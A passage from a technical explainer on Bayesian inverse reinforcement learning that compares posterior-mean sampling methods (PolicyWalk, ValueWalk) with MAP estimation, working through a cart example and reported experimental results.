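The posterior puts most of its probability on rewards that make the dock better than the corridor, but it leaves 29 per cent on constant rewards, under which no state is better for the cart than any other.

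Ramachandran and Amir match the prior to the problem. Someone who knows nothing about the rewards can use a uniform prior between a minimum and a maximum. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero fits better. For planning problems with a few goal states, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at the low and high ends. They also offer a flat prior with no limits, but this cannot work with the likelihood above because adding a constant to every reward leaves that likelihood unchanged. The posterior would spread over an infinite range and have no mean.

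The denominator of the likelihood also depends on the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir absorb it into a constant when they write the posterior. Without the denominator, adding 1 to both of the cart's rewards would raise every Q-value by 10 and multiply the computed likelihood of five actions by $e^{50}$, even though the cart would behave the same way. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) called this ad hoc choice probably the weakest point of the approach, and later samplers keep the denominator.

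### The best policy under uncertainty

An apprentice has to choose one policy without knowing which reward is true. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the highest expected return under the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. For a fixed policy, the value is linear in the reward, so

$$E\big[V^\pi(s,R)\big] = V^\pi\big(s,E[R]\big).$$

Averaging a policy's value over thousands of candidate rewards gives the same number as computing its value once for the average reward. Whichever policy is best for the average reward is therefore best on average. (They state the theorem for every norm of the losses across states, but this argument establishes it only for the loss from a given start or the sum over states.)

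Suppose the cart can go from a corridor worth nothing to the dock or to the loading bay. The posterior gives a 90 per cent chance that the dock is worth 1 per step and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth $-5$, perhaps because the charger is faulty. The bay is certainly worth 0.3. The dock's mean reward is 0.4, so the theorem sends the cart there for an expected return of 3.6, against 2.7 at the bay. In one case out of ten, however, the cart loses 45. A designer who wants to avoid that outcome needs the whole posterior, because the mean no longer contains the information. (Choi and Kim raise a different objection to the mean, which the next section covers.)

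### PolicyWalk

With nine candidate rewards, a computer can calculate the posterior directly. With 100 states and three possible rewards each, there are $3^{100}$ candidates. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of rewards:

1. Start at a random reward and find its optimal policy.
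2. Propose a neighbouring reward, which differs by one grid step in one state.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, find the new optimal policy, starting the search from the old one.
4. Divide the posterior density of the proposal by that of the current reward. If the ratio is at least 1, move. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
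5. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

The unknown $p(D)$ cancels in the ratio, so the sampler never needs it.

Suppose the walk for the cart is at $(0,0)$, with the policy of always staying put, and the sampler proposes $(0,1)$. Moving from the corridor to the dock is now worth 9 and waiting is worth 0, so the sampler must update the policy. The density ratio is $0.0738/0.0313 = 2.36$, which is above 1, so the sampler accepts the proposal. It would accept a proposal to go back 42 per cent of the time. In the long run, the walk spends 22.5 per cent of its steps at $(0,1)$ and 9.5 per cent at $(0,0)$, as in the table. The average of the recorded rewards estimates the posterior mean, which here is $(-0.44, 0.44)$.

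Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior and $N$ states, the walk comes within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2\log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps if the largest reward is of order $1/N$. They consider this condition harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards. But if $\beta$ stays fixed, smaller rewards make the expert's actions more random under the model. With $\beta = 1$ and the cart's rewards within 0.01 of zero, the model gives the better action a probability barely above one half, whatever the rewards are within that range. Raising $\beta$ to compensate makes the bound grow exponentially with $N$.

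The experiments used random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated expert was a learner stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Although neither expert followed the Boltzmann model exactly, PolicyWalk came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. In simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states, such as two that differ only in whether a door is locked, improved the results further.

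Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found PolicyWalk less effective. They started their version from Ng and Russell's solution, because other starting points generally did worse, and it improved on that solution consistently but only slightly. Averaged over 100 random problems, its policies did not beat the demonstrator's. Their own sampler, which infers $\beta$ along with the reward, beat the demonstrator even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. However, their simulated demonstrators followed the Boltzmann model, which favoured a sampler built on it.

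### Reducing the cost of planning

Step 3 takes the most computation. Computing the likelihood requires optimal Q-values, which are found by solving a planning problem. Reusing the old policy helps, but the sampler still has to check every proposal, and it may need hundreds of thousands of them because neighbouring samples are similar.

*Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* (Michini and How, 2012) reduces the number of proposals. Demonstrations in one corner of a building reveal little about rewards in the opposite corner, so the sampler concentrates on states similar to those the expert visited. It also raises the acceptance ratio to a growing power, which makes the walk increasingly favour the most probable rewards. In a grid of 225 states, the two changes together made the sampler converge about ten times faster.

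This speed comes partly from sampling the posterior less accurately. Rewards far from the demonstrations stay near their starting values, so their spread in the samples does not reflect the real uncertainty. The growing power also distorts the distribution, turning the walk into a search for good rewards that no longer measures how plausible the others are. At a power of 25, the cart's 42 per cent chance of moving from $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$ drops to about one in two billion.

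Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, removed planning from the likelihood altogether. Their method needs a set of training tasks for which both the expert's behaviour and the reward are known. They give the example of clinical records in which doctors have written down the goal of treatment. For a candidate reward $R$, the method estimates the probability of a state and action from the training examples $(s_j,a_j,R_j)$:

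$$\hat p(s,a\mid R) = \frac{\sum_j K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\,K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)}.$$

The kernels $K$ and $K'$ are large for similar inputs and small for different ones, so the estimate is high if experts with similar rewards often took similar actions in similar states. Mandyam and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, and training rewards that cover the space well, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that produce the true expert's behaviour, though it remains ambiguous which of those rewards is the expert's.

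Kernel estimates need many examples when the reward has many parameters. In a five-by-five grid with a separate reward for each cell, the posterior mean led to the correct corner but was wrong in several other cells. Mandyam and colleagues therefore switched to a few reward weights on known or learned features. In a simulated sepsis ward, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps, the method lost less value than AVRIL, a variational method explained in a later section. Part of this advantage came from demonstrations on four training tasks, which AVRIL did not receive.

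### ValueWalk: from Q-values to rewards

Going from a reward to its optimal Q-values requires planning, but the reverse takes only subtraction. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a sampler, ValueWalk, that proposes Q-values and calculates the reward from the Bellman equation:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

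The cart's Q-values from the first section are 8.1 for staying in the corridor, 9 for moving to the dock, 10 for staying at the dock and 9.1 for leaving. The best value is 9 in the corridor and 10 at the dock. Subtracting 0.9 times the best value at the next location from each Q-value recovers the original rewards without planning: $8.1-8.1=0$, $9-9=0$, $10-9=1$ and $9.1-8.1=1$. If the sampler now proposes 11 for staying at the dock, that action's reward becomes 1.1 and the reward for moving there from the corridor drops to $-0.9$.

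Each reward has exactly one set of optimal Q-values, so a sampler can draw Q-values instead of rewards if it corrects for the change of variables. The correction is needed because the prior is a density over rewards, and the same small region can have a different volume when measured in Q-values. ValueWalk multiplies the prior density by the determinant of $I-\gamma\bar P$, where $\bar P$ contains the transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the best policy. For the cart, this factor is 0.1 when the best policy is to go to the dock and stay there, and 0.01 when it is to stay put at both locations. In practice, Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting the factor made no significant difference to the samples.

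The calculation is also differentiable if a smooth function replaces the maximum. ValueWalk can then use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the gradient of the posterior to propose long moves that the sampler will probably accept.

Bajgar and colleagues first tested the sampler on a three-by-three grid with 50 demonstrated steps. The goal in the top right corner had a reward of 10, and a hazard beside it had a reward of $-30$. ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced distributions that did not differ significantly for any of the nine rewards. The goal's reward remained uncertain and could be slightly negative, because an expert who hurries to a place where the episode ends may want to be there or may want to escape penalties everywhere else. The goal's reward is negative only in samples where other rewards are negative too.

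To compare speed, Bajgar and colleagues measured the seconds per effective sample, which allows for the fact that successive samples resemble each other. They also gave PolicyWalk the Hamiltonian method:

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk, Hamiltonian | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce a thousand effective samples, while ValueWalk would take about 13 minutes. The Hamiltonian method makes sampling 13 times faster, and working with Q-values makes it a further 24 times faster.

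ValueWalk also handles continuous states, by sampling the parameters of a function that computes Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three standard control tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a spacecraft. It reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, although both came close with 15. With more demonstrations, it predicted held-out expert actions more accurately and with more certainty. Training took between 2 and 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. These runs used the single observed next state instead of averaging over possible next states, so their samples come from an approximate posterior. On small problems, which don't need this approximation, ValueWalk serves as a benchmark for faster methods.

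### A wrong β or discount factor

PolicyWalk and ValueWalk agree because they use the same prior, likelihood, and values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Their agreement shows that both sample the posterior correctly, but it is not evidence that the demonstrator behaves as the likelihood assumes. If the demonstrator behaves differently, even an exact posterior can concentrate on the wrong rewards.

The five actions from the cart example show what $\beta$ does. The true reward is $(0,1)$, and only the assumed $\beta$ changes:

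| Assumed β | True reward (0, 1) | Constant rewards, together | Rewards that favour the corridor, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 33% | 22% |
| 1 | 22% | 29% | 3% |
| 5 | 9% | 82% | 0% |

With $\beta = 0.2$, the expert is assumed to be so careless that its actions are hardly evidence about the reward. With $\beta = 5$, a cart that preferred the dock would almost never have left it, so the single mistake makes indifference the best explanation. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. A higher $\beta$ also concentrates the posterior on fewer rewards, so a robot that relies on this posterior acts less cautiously.

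The cart example is compatible with the seemingly opposite result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in $\beta$. The likelihood depends only on $\beta$ times the reward, so with unlimited data and no restriction on scale, an observer who assumes a $\beta$ five times too high infers rewards five times too small, and the optimal policy stays the same. The cart's prior prevented this rescaling by allowing only three reward levels. Any prior that favours a certain scale has a weaker version of the same effect, which matters most when there are few demonstrations.

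*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested wrong values of $\beta$ in small grids with simulated experts that ranged from random to optimal. Overall, slightly underestimating the expert's rationality did less harm than overestimating it, and with very few demonstrations an underestimate even gave the best results. The method was variational, but the likelihood was the same. Inferring $\beta$ from the data, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do, avoids a fixed guess, but the prior then determines how the product of $\beta$ and reward is divided between the two.

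A wrong discount factor is more serious. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that none of the standard demonstrator models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong transition probabilities. Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. If the cart's dock has a potential of 100 and the reward is shaped with $\gamma = 0.9$, the cart earns 90 for arriving at the dock, $-9$ for each step it stays and $-99$ for leaving, and it behaves exactly as it did with the original reward. An observer who believes that $\gamma$ is 0.99 sees the same behaviour in both cases and must draw the same conclusion. But at 0.99 the best policy for the original reward is to stay at the dock, while the best policy for the shaped reward is to avoid it, because the penalties for staying add up to $-900$. The observer's conclusion must therefore be wrong in at least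 one case.

### Biased demonstrators

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as independent slips that are rarer the more reward they lose, but people also repeat the same mistake. Suppose a driver who wants to reach the dock waits in the corridor ten times out of habit. With $\beta = 1$, each wait adds new evidence under the model, and the posterior favours $(1,0)$ over the true $(0,1)$ by about 8,000 to 1. More demonstrations of the same habit raise these odds further.

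*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated biased demonstrators by changing one part of the planning calculation at a time. Some were short-sighted, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and others overestimated their control over events. The test problems had ten states and 64 possible rewards, few enough to compute the posterior exactly rather than by sampling. When the observer treated a biased demonstrator as only noisy, the posterior could be worse than the prior, and in those cases the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations.

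With the correct model and 30 recorded steps, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. In the driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whatever speed they prefer, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, which reveals the preference. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noise.

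### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to learn a person's biases and reward together without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer can learn only the resulting policy, $p(R)$, and for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

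A cart that drives to the dock may be maximising a reward for being there, minimising a reward for being elsewhere, or following a fixed route regardless of reward. Observing the cart in varied circumstances resolved much of the ambiguity in the first section, but it does not help here, because a planner that always takes the worst action for $-R$ behaves exactly like one that always takes the best action for $R$, in every environment.

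The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. A short addition to any program for the policy gives an explanation in which the person ignores reward, and reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds only a few symbols. A realistic explanation is probably longer than these absurd ones, because it would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That difference in length is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments, but the sign reversal alone is enough to make simplicity an inadequate guide, since it turns everything a person wants into something to avoid.

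The likelihood of behaviour given a reward is undefined without a probability for each planner. The Boltzmann model provides these probabilities by assuming a single planner. Even a sampler that infers $\beta$ assumes it is positive. If $\beta$ could be negative, the cart's behaviour would fit $(0,1)$ with $\beta = 1$ and $(1,0)$ with $\beta = -1$ equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think this makes the problem hopeless. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone, and an algorithm could start from a few of these. One plausible candidate is that $\beta$ is positive. The assumptions may not need to be perfect either. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred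 reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error. Without those conditions, even small biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

This reply gives a reason to pursue partial progress, but it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because we can measure the error in a human model only with people whose rewards we already know. Mandyam and colleagues' training tasks provide such data if the notes state the doctors' real goals. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they doubted that such records are reliable, since the biases that distort people's actions may also distort their reports of their own preferences.

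## The single most probable reward: Choi and Kim's MAP inference

Ramachandran and Amir's theorem recommends the posterior mean to anyone who has to choose one policy. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the mean averages over every reward, including infinitely many under which the expert's own actions would be mistakes. They proposed the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate instead, which is the single reward with the highest posterior density:

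$$R_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_R\,\big[\log p(D\mid R) + \log p(R)\big].$$

Finding this reward is an optimisation problem, so it needs no random walk.

### A chain of five states

Choi and Kim's example has five states in a row, $s_1$ to $s_5$, and a discount factor of 0.9. One action, *advance*, moves the agent one state to the right with probability 0.6 and one to the left with probability 0.4. The other, *reset*, always takes it to $s_1$. The true reward is 0.1 at $s_1$, 1 at $s_5$ and zero in between, and the best policy is to advance everywhere. The observer sees optimal actions for all five states, knows that the three middle rewards are zero, and has to infer the other two, $R_1$ and $R_5$.

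The first step is to find which pairs $(R_1,R_5)$ make the expert's policy optimal. Suppose that a move off either end leaves the agent where it is. Rewards depend only on the current state, so the two actions differ only in where they lead. From $s_1$, advancing leads to $s_2$ or back to $s_1$, while resetting always leads to $s_1$. Advancing is therefore at least as good exactly when $V_2 \ge V_1$, where the values are those of the expert's policy. As $R_1$ rises, this condition fails before those for the other states, so the boundary lies where $V_1 = V_2$. Values scale with rewards, so both can be set to 1, and the remaining numbers follow from the value equation for each state:

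- At $s_1$, $1 = R_1 + 0.9$, so $R_1 = 0.1$.
- At $s_2$, $1 = 0.9\,(0.4 + 0.6\,V_3)$, so $V_3 = 1.185$.
- The same equation at $s_3$ and $s_4$ gives $V_4 = 1.528$ and $V_5 = 2.040$.
- At $s_5$, $2.040 = R_5 + 0.9\,(0.4 \times 1.528 + 0.6 \times 2.040)$, so $R_5 = 0.388$.

The boundary is the line $R_1 = 0.258\,R_5$. Choi and Kim call the set of rewards on the expert's side of this line the reward optimality region. The true reward, with $R_1/R_5 = 0.1$, is well inside the region.

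With Gaussian priors centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean falls outside the region, and its optimal policy resets in $s_1$. With a uniform prior, the optimal policy for the posterior mean resets in both $s_1$ and $s_2$. The optimal policy for the MAP reward matches the expert's in both cases.

The Gaussian priors favoured the mean less than they appear to. They have a standard deviation of 1, but the example limits both rewards to between 0 and 1. Truncating the priors to this range moves their means from the true $(0.1, 1)$ to about $(0.47, 0.54)$, far outside the region. The MAP reward is also inaccurate. Under the uniform prior, the likelihood of these demonstrations always rises as $R_1$ falls and $R_5$ rises, so the MAP reward is the corner $(0,1)$, which assigns $s_1$ a reward of 0 instead of 0.1.

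### Why the mean contradicts the expert

Suppose that $\beta = 1$, the prior is uniform and the observer sees one action per state. About half the posterior probability then lies inside the region, and the posterior mean is roughly $(0.25, 0.64)$. Under this mean reward, staying at $s_1$ forever earns $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$, while the expert's policy earns about 1.9 from the same start. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, these are also the average returns over the whole posterior, so an apprentice who believes this posterior would expect a higher return from staying at $s_1$. Under the true reward, however, staying earns 1.0 and the expert's policy earns 2.14.

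The apprentice can disregard the observed action in $s_1$ because the likelihood treats it as very weak evidence. Under the true reward, the two actions in $s_1$ differ in Q-value by only 0.11, so with $\beta = 1$ the model gives the expert a 53 per cent chance of advancing, whereas the actual expert always advances. A larger $\beta$ would describe this expert better and would also bring the mean back inside the region. The region is convex because it is defined by linear inequalities, so any average of rewards inside it is inside too. As $\beta$ grows, the posterior puts almost all its weight on the region, and the mean moves inside it. Repeating the same demonstrations many times has a similar effect, because the posterior then concentrates on the corner $(0,1)$. The example therefore shows a problem with the mean when data are few and the likelihood understates the expert's reliability.

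### Earlier algorithms as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim's second argument for MAP is that it unifies the field. Ramachandran and Amir had already shown that Ng and Russell's linear program returns the MAP reward under a Laplacian prior if the expert is optimal and the observer knows the complete policy. The program's penalty on absolute rewards is the logarithm of that prior. Choi and Kim generalised the likelihood to $p(D\mid R) \propto \exp(\beta f(D;R))$, where $f$ measures how well a reward fits the behaviour, and recovered five algorithms:

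| Algorithm | Measure of fit, $f$ | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from recorded trajectories | Expert's estimated value minus the optimal value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | Minus the same shortfall, or minus its square | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game | Learner's lead over the expert on its worst feature | Uniform |
| Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching | Minus the squared difference between the learner's and expert's action probabilities | Uniform |
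| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the demonstrated paths | Uniform |

Choi and Kim (2015) published the full proofs, which are short, in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With a uniform prior, $\log p(R)$ is constant, so maximising the posterior means maximising $f$. A Gaussian prior centred on zero adds a penalty on the squared rewards, the same penalty that maximum margin planning uses.

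This result is partly a relabelling, since exponentiating any objective gives a "likelihood" of this kind. Only the maximum-entropy row contains an actual probability of the demonstrations. The others leave out the denominator, as Ramachandran and Amir's posterior does. The MAP framework also does not remove the ambiguity of rewards. A reward of zero everywhere maximises the first two measures of fit, and the Gaussian prior in the second row also favours it. Maximum margin planning avoids this answer through the loss function that the theorem leaves out.

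MAP inference lets a designer take the measure of fit from one algorithm and add prior knowledge that the original algorithm had no way to include. Choi and Kim tested such combinations.

### Following the gradient

To climb the posterior, an algorithm needs to know how the optimal values change with the reward. Choi and Kim proved that $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are convex functions of the reward and differentiable almost everywhere. The optimal value is the highest of the values of the fixed policies, each of which is linear in the reward. In the chain, with non-negative rewards,

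$$V^*(s_1) = \max\,(2.74\,R_1 + 1.87\,R_5,\; 10\,R_1).$$

The first expression is the value of advancing everywhere, and the second is the value of staying at $s_1$. They are equal on the boundary $R_1 = 0.258\,R_5$, where the slope in $R_1$ jumps from 2.74 to 10. Such kinks occur only on the boundaries between regions, and these boundaries have zero volume. Neu and Szepesvári had already proved differentiability almost everywhere in a different way, but Choi and Kim's proof also shows where differentiability fails.

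Inside the region for policy $\pi$, the gradient of the Q-values is $(I-\gamma T E^\pi)^{-1}$, where $T$ holds the transition probabilities and $E^\pi$ selects the policy's action in each state. Its entries are the discounted numbers of times the agent will take each action in each state. For the Boltzmann likelihood, the chain rule then gives

$$\nabla \log p(D\mid R) = \beta \sum_{(s,a)\in D}\Big[\nabla Q^*(s,a) - \sum_{a'} p(a'\mid s,R)\,\nabla Q^*(s,a')\Big].$$

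The update raises the reward of states that the demonstrated action leads to more often than the model's average action does, and lowers the reward of states it leads to less often. It also adds the gradient of the log-prior.

Each new reward could require a new planning problem, so the algorithm keeps a cache:

1. Choose a starting reward, find its optimal policy and store the policy with the inequalities that define its region.
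2. Take a step along the gradient of the posterior.
3. Check whether the new reward satisfies the inequalities of the current policy. If it does, keep the policy and its gradient matrices.
4. Otherwise, look for a stored region that contains the new reward.
5. If there is none, solve the planning problem and store the new policy and region. Return to step 2.

In the chain, all rewards with $R_1$ below $0.258\,R_5$ lead to the same policy, so a search that stays in this region needs to plan only once. On the gridworlds below, the cache made the gradient method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

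The method may stop at a local maximum because the log-likelihood is a difference of two convex functions. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, avoided this problem by assuming that the expert never errs. The likelihood is then 1 inside the optimality region and 0 outside. With a Gaussian prior of mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the MAP reward minimises $\tfrac12 (R-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(R-\mu)$ subject to the region's linear inequalities. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

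However, if the prior mean lies outside the region, the solution is on the boundary. With a prior mean of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and equal variances, the chain's solution is about $(0.15, 0.59)$. Advancing and resetting in $s_1$ are equally good under this reward, so it is consistent with the expert's action but gives no reason to prefer it.

### Gridworld and car-race results

Choi and Kim compared their method, MAP-B, with Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, which they call BIRL. Both use the same prior and likelihood, so the difference is whether the algorithm returns the peak or the mean. The grids followed Abbeel and Ng's design, with 576 or 1,024 states and one reward weight per region. Each run used 10 trajectories of 50 steps from an optimal expert. The table gives the value lost by following the learned reward's policy, averaged over 10 sets of demonstrations:

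| Method and prior | 576 states, 36 weights | 576 states, 144 weights | 1,024 states, 64 weights | 1,024 states, 256 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRL, Gaussian | 2.21 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| MAP-B, Gaussian | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| BIRL, uniform | 1.38 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 2.24 |
| MAP-B, uniform | 0.13 | 0.57 | 1.63 | 1.34 |

Choi and Kim describe MAP-B as consistently better than BIRL in lost value and in the distance between learned and true weights, but this holds only with the Gaussian prior, where three of the four margins are small. With the uniform prior, MAP-B lost more value than BIRL in one of the four settings, and its learned weights were further from the true weights in all four (10.50 against 7.89 in the largest setting).

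The Gaussian prior was the distribution that had generated the true weights, an advantage few real users would have. The prior also helped when added to other measures of fit. In the largest problem, with 1,024 weights, it cut the lost value from 1.91 to 1.21 for policy matching and from 2.91 to 1.88 for maximum entropy. MAP-B's lost value on the same problem was 0.87, and Choi and Kim report no BIRL result for it.

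Distance between reward weights is a poor test. Choi and Kim dropped it in 2015 because nearly identical rewards can produce very different policies, and distant rewards can produce the same policy.

The difference in speed is clearer. MAP-B converged much sooner than BIRL with 36 weights, and its lead grew with 144. BIRL's sampler needs many more iterations, each with its own planning step. Slow sampling also complicates the comparison of accuracy, because a mean computed from too few independent samples is inaccurate. Choi and Kim stopped the sampler after 20,000 iterations in the 2015 gridworld tests, so some of MAP's advantage may come from stopping the sampler before it converged.

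The second experiment was a simplified car race with 3,150 states. The reward had five weights, for reaching the goal, leaving the track, and being on the track at zero, low or high speed. The car responded to its controls 90 per cent of the time at low speed but only 60 per cent at high speed. Both methods learned to imitate an expert who preferred low speed. They differed on a fast expert, whose true weights were 1 for the goal and 0.1 for high speed:

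| | Weight on goal | Weight on high speed | Steps to goal | Steps at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | 1.00 | 0.10 | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| BIRL | 0.96 | 0.32 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
| MAP-B | 1.00 | 0.29 | 24.8 | 16.0 |

Both methods overestimate the reward for high speed about threefold. The BIRL weights are only slightly worse, but the difference is enough to make the car delay finishing to collect more reward for speeding. The learned policies differ far more than the learned rewards, so a small error in either reward estimate can matter.

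### Mean or MAP?

The two sides use different losses. Ramachandran and Amir minimise the expected loss of return, which favours the posterior mean if the prior and likelihood are right. Choi and Kim want a reward whose policy agrees with the demonstrations. Maximising the posterior density does not guarantee this, since a strong prior can also pull the posterior's peak out of the optimality region. Their experiments suggest it usually works, though.

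MAP is harder to justify as a decision rule. Textbooks often present it as the limit of Bayes estimators under a loss that is zero within a small distance of the truth and constant beyond it, as that distance shrinks to zero. This loss penalizes a near miss as much as a gross error, which is a strange way to judge a reward function. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) shows that even this justification does not hold in general. Ramachandran and Amir raised a more practical objection, that IRL posteriors typically have several peaks and the highest need not be representative. The highest peak can be so narrow that it contains less probability than a lower, broader one.

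The MAP estimate also depends on how the designer parameterizes the reward. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) calls this a well-known defect of MAP inference for continuous quantities. Suppose the posterior density for the reward $r$ at the cart's charging dock is $r e^{-r}$, which peaks at $r = 1$. If the loading bay is certainly worth 1.5, a cart that uses the MAP reward goes to the bay. Another designer expresses the same beliefs in terms of $\theta = \log r$. This multiplies the density by $dr/d\theta = r$, giving $r^2 e^{-r}$, which peaks at $r = 2$, so the cart goes to the dock. The mean of $r$ is 2 in both cases.

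*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) makes the same point about neural networks, where the most probable parameters change when the same model is written in different coordinates. A sampler can correct for how the new coordinates stretch the space, as ValueWalk does when it moves between rewards and Q-values, but an optimiser that applies the same correction still finds only the peak for the coordinates in which its density is defined.

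A later experiment compared the two estimates on harder tasks. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, inferred rewards for five Atari games from 12 ranked demonstrations. Their likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one trajectory ranks above another is a logistic function of the difference in total reward. This likelihood requires no planning, and because only the last layer of the reward network varied, a laptop could draw 100,000 posterior samples in about five minutes. They then trained one policy on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward, with these average game scores:

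| Game | Mean reward | MAP reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 1,119 | 961 |

Each score is an average over 30 games. The mean did better in Enduro and Seaquest, the only two where the difference is large compared with the variation from one game to the next. Choi and Kim's preference for MAP therefore does not carry over to every problem. However, the Atari likelihood differs from theirs, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the choice of estimate from luck in training the policies.

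Both estimates discard the spread of the posterior. In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues evaluated a policy that does nothing until the game times out. Its true score is zero, but its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies. Its fifth-percentile return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that partly trained policy. Someone who had only the mean reward would choose the do-nothing policy, but the full posterior shows that its high predicted return is very uncertain.

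A wide spread does not always mean that a policy is bad. In Breakout, the policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401, but its fifth-percentile return was −370, probably because no demonstration had reached the upper rows of bricks. The spread showed what the observer needed to ask about, and after Brown and colleagues added one game by this policy and one by a do-nothing policy to the ranking, the MAP policy's fifth percentile rose to 289.

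Many researchers still use point estimates because they take little computation. The method that *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) calls Bayesian IRL follows the gradient of the log-likelihood and returns one reward. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) infers what people want from the state in which they have left their surroundings. It tried sampling the posterior and taking the mean, but did not pursue this because it was slower and noisier than the gradient method in initial tests. The paper still suggests that the full distribution could support cautious policies and questions to the user.

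### Gaussian-process rewards

In the methods above, the reward is either a separate number for each state or a weighted sum of features. Neither can express a rule such as "drive fast unless the police are near" unless the designer supplies a feature for the combination. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) removed this restriction by using a Gaussian process as a prior over reward functions. A Gaussian process treats the rewards at any set of states as jointly Gaussian, with a covariance (the kernel) that is high for states with similar features, so those states tend to have similar rewards.

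Their method, GPIRL, learns the rewards $u$ at a limited set of points and the kernel settings $\theta$, which include a relevance weight for each feature. The kernel then determines the rewards $r$ at all other states by interpolation, $r = K_{r,u}^\top K_{u,u}^{-1}u$, where the matrices $K$ contain the covariances. GPIRL maximises

$$\log p(D\mid r) + \log p(u,\theta),$$

with the maximum-entropy likelihood for the first term. This is again a MAP estimate, now of the rewards and the kernel together.

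Maximising a density caused a problem here because the prior density grows without limit if all the rewards shrink towards zero while the kernel makes them perfectly correlated. The "most probable" reward then explains nothing. To prevent this, Levine and colleagues added a penalty on kernels that make two points nearly redundant. They also restarted the search from several random points, because the objective has local peaks.

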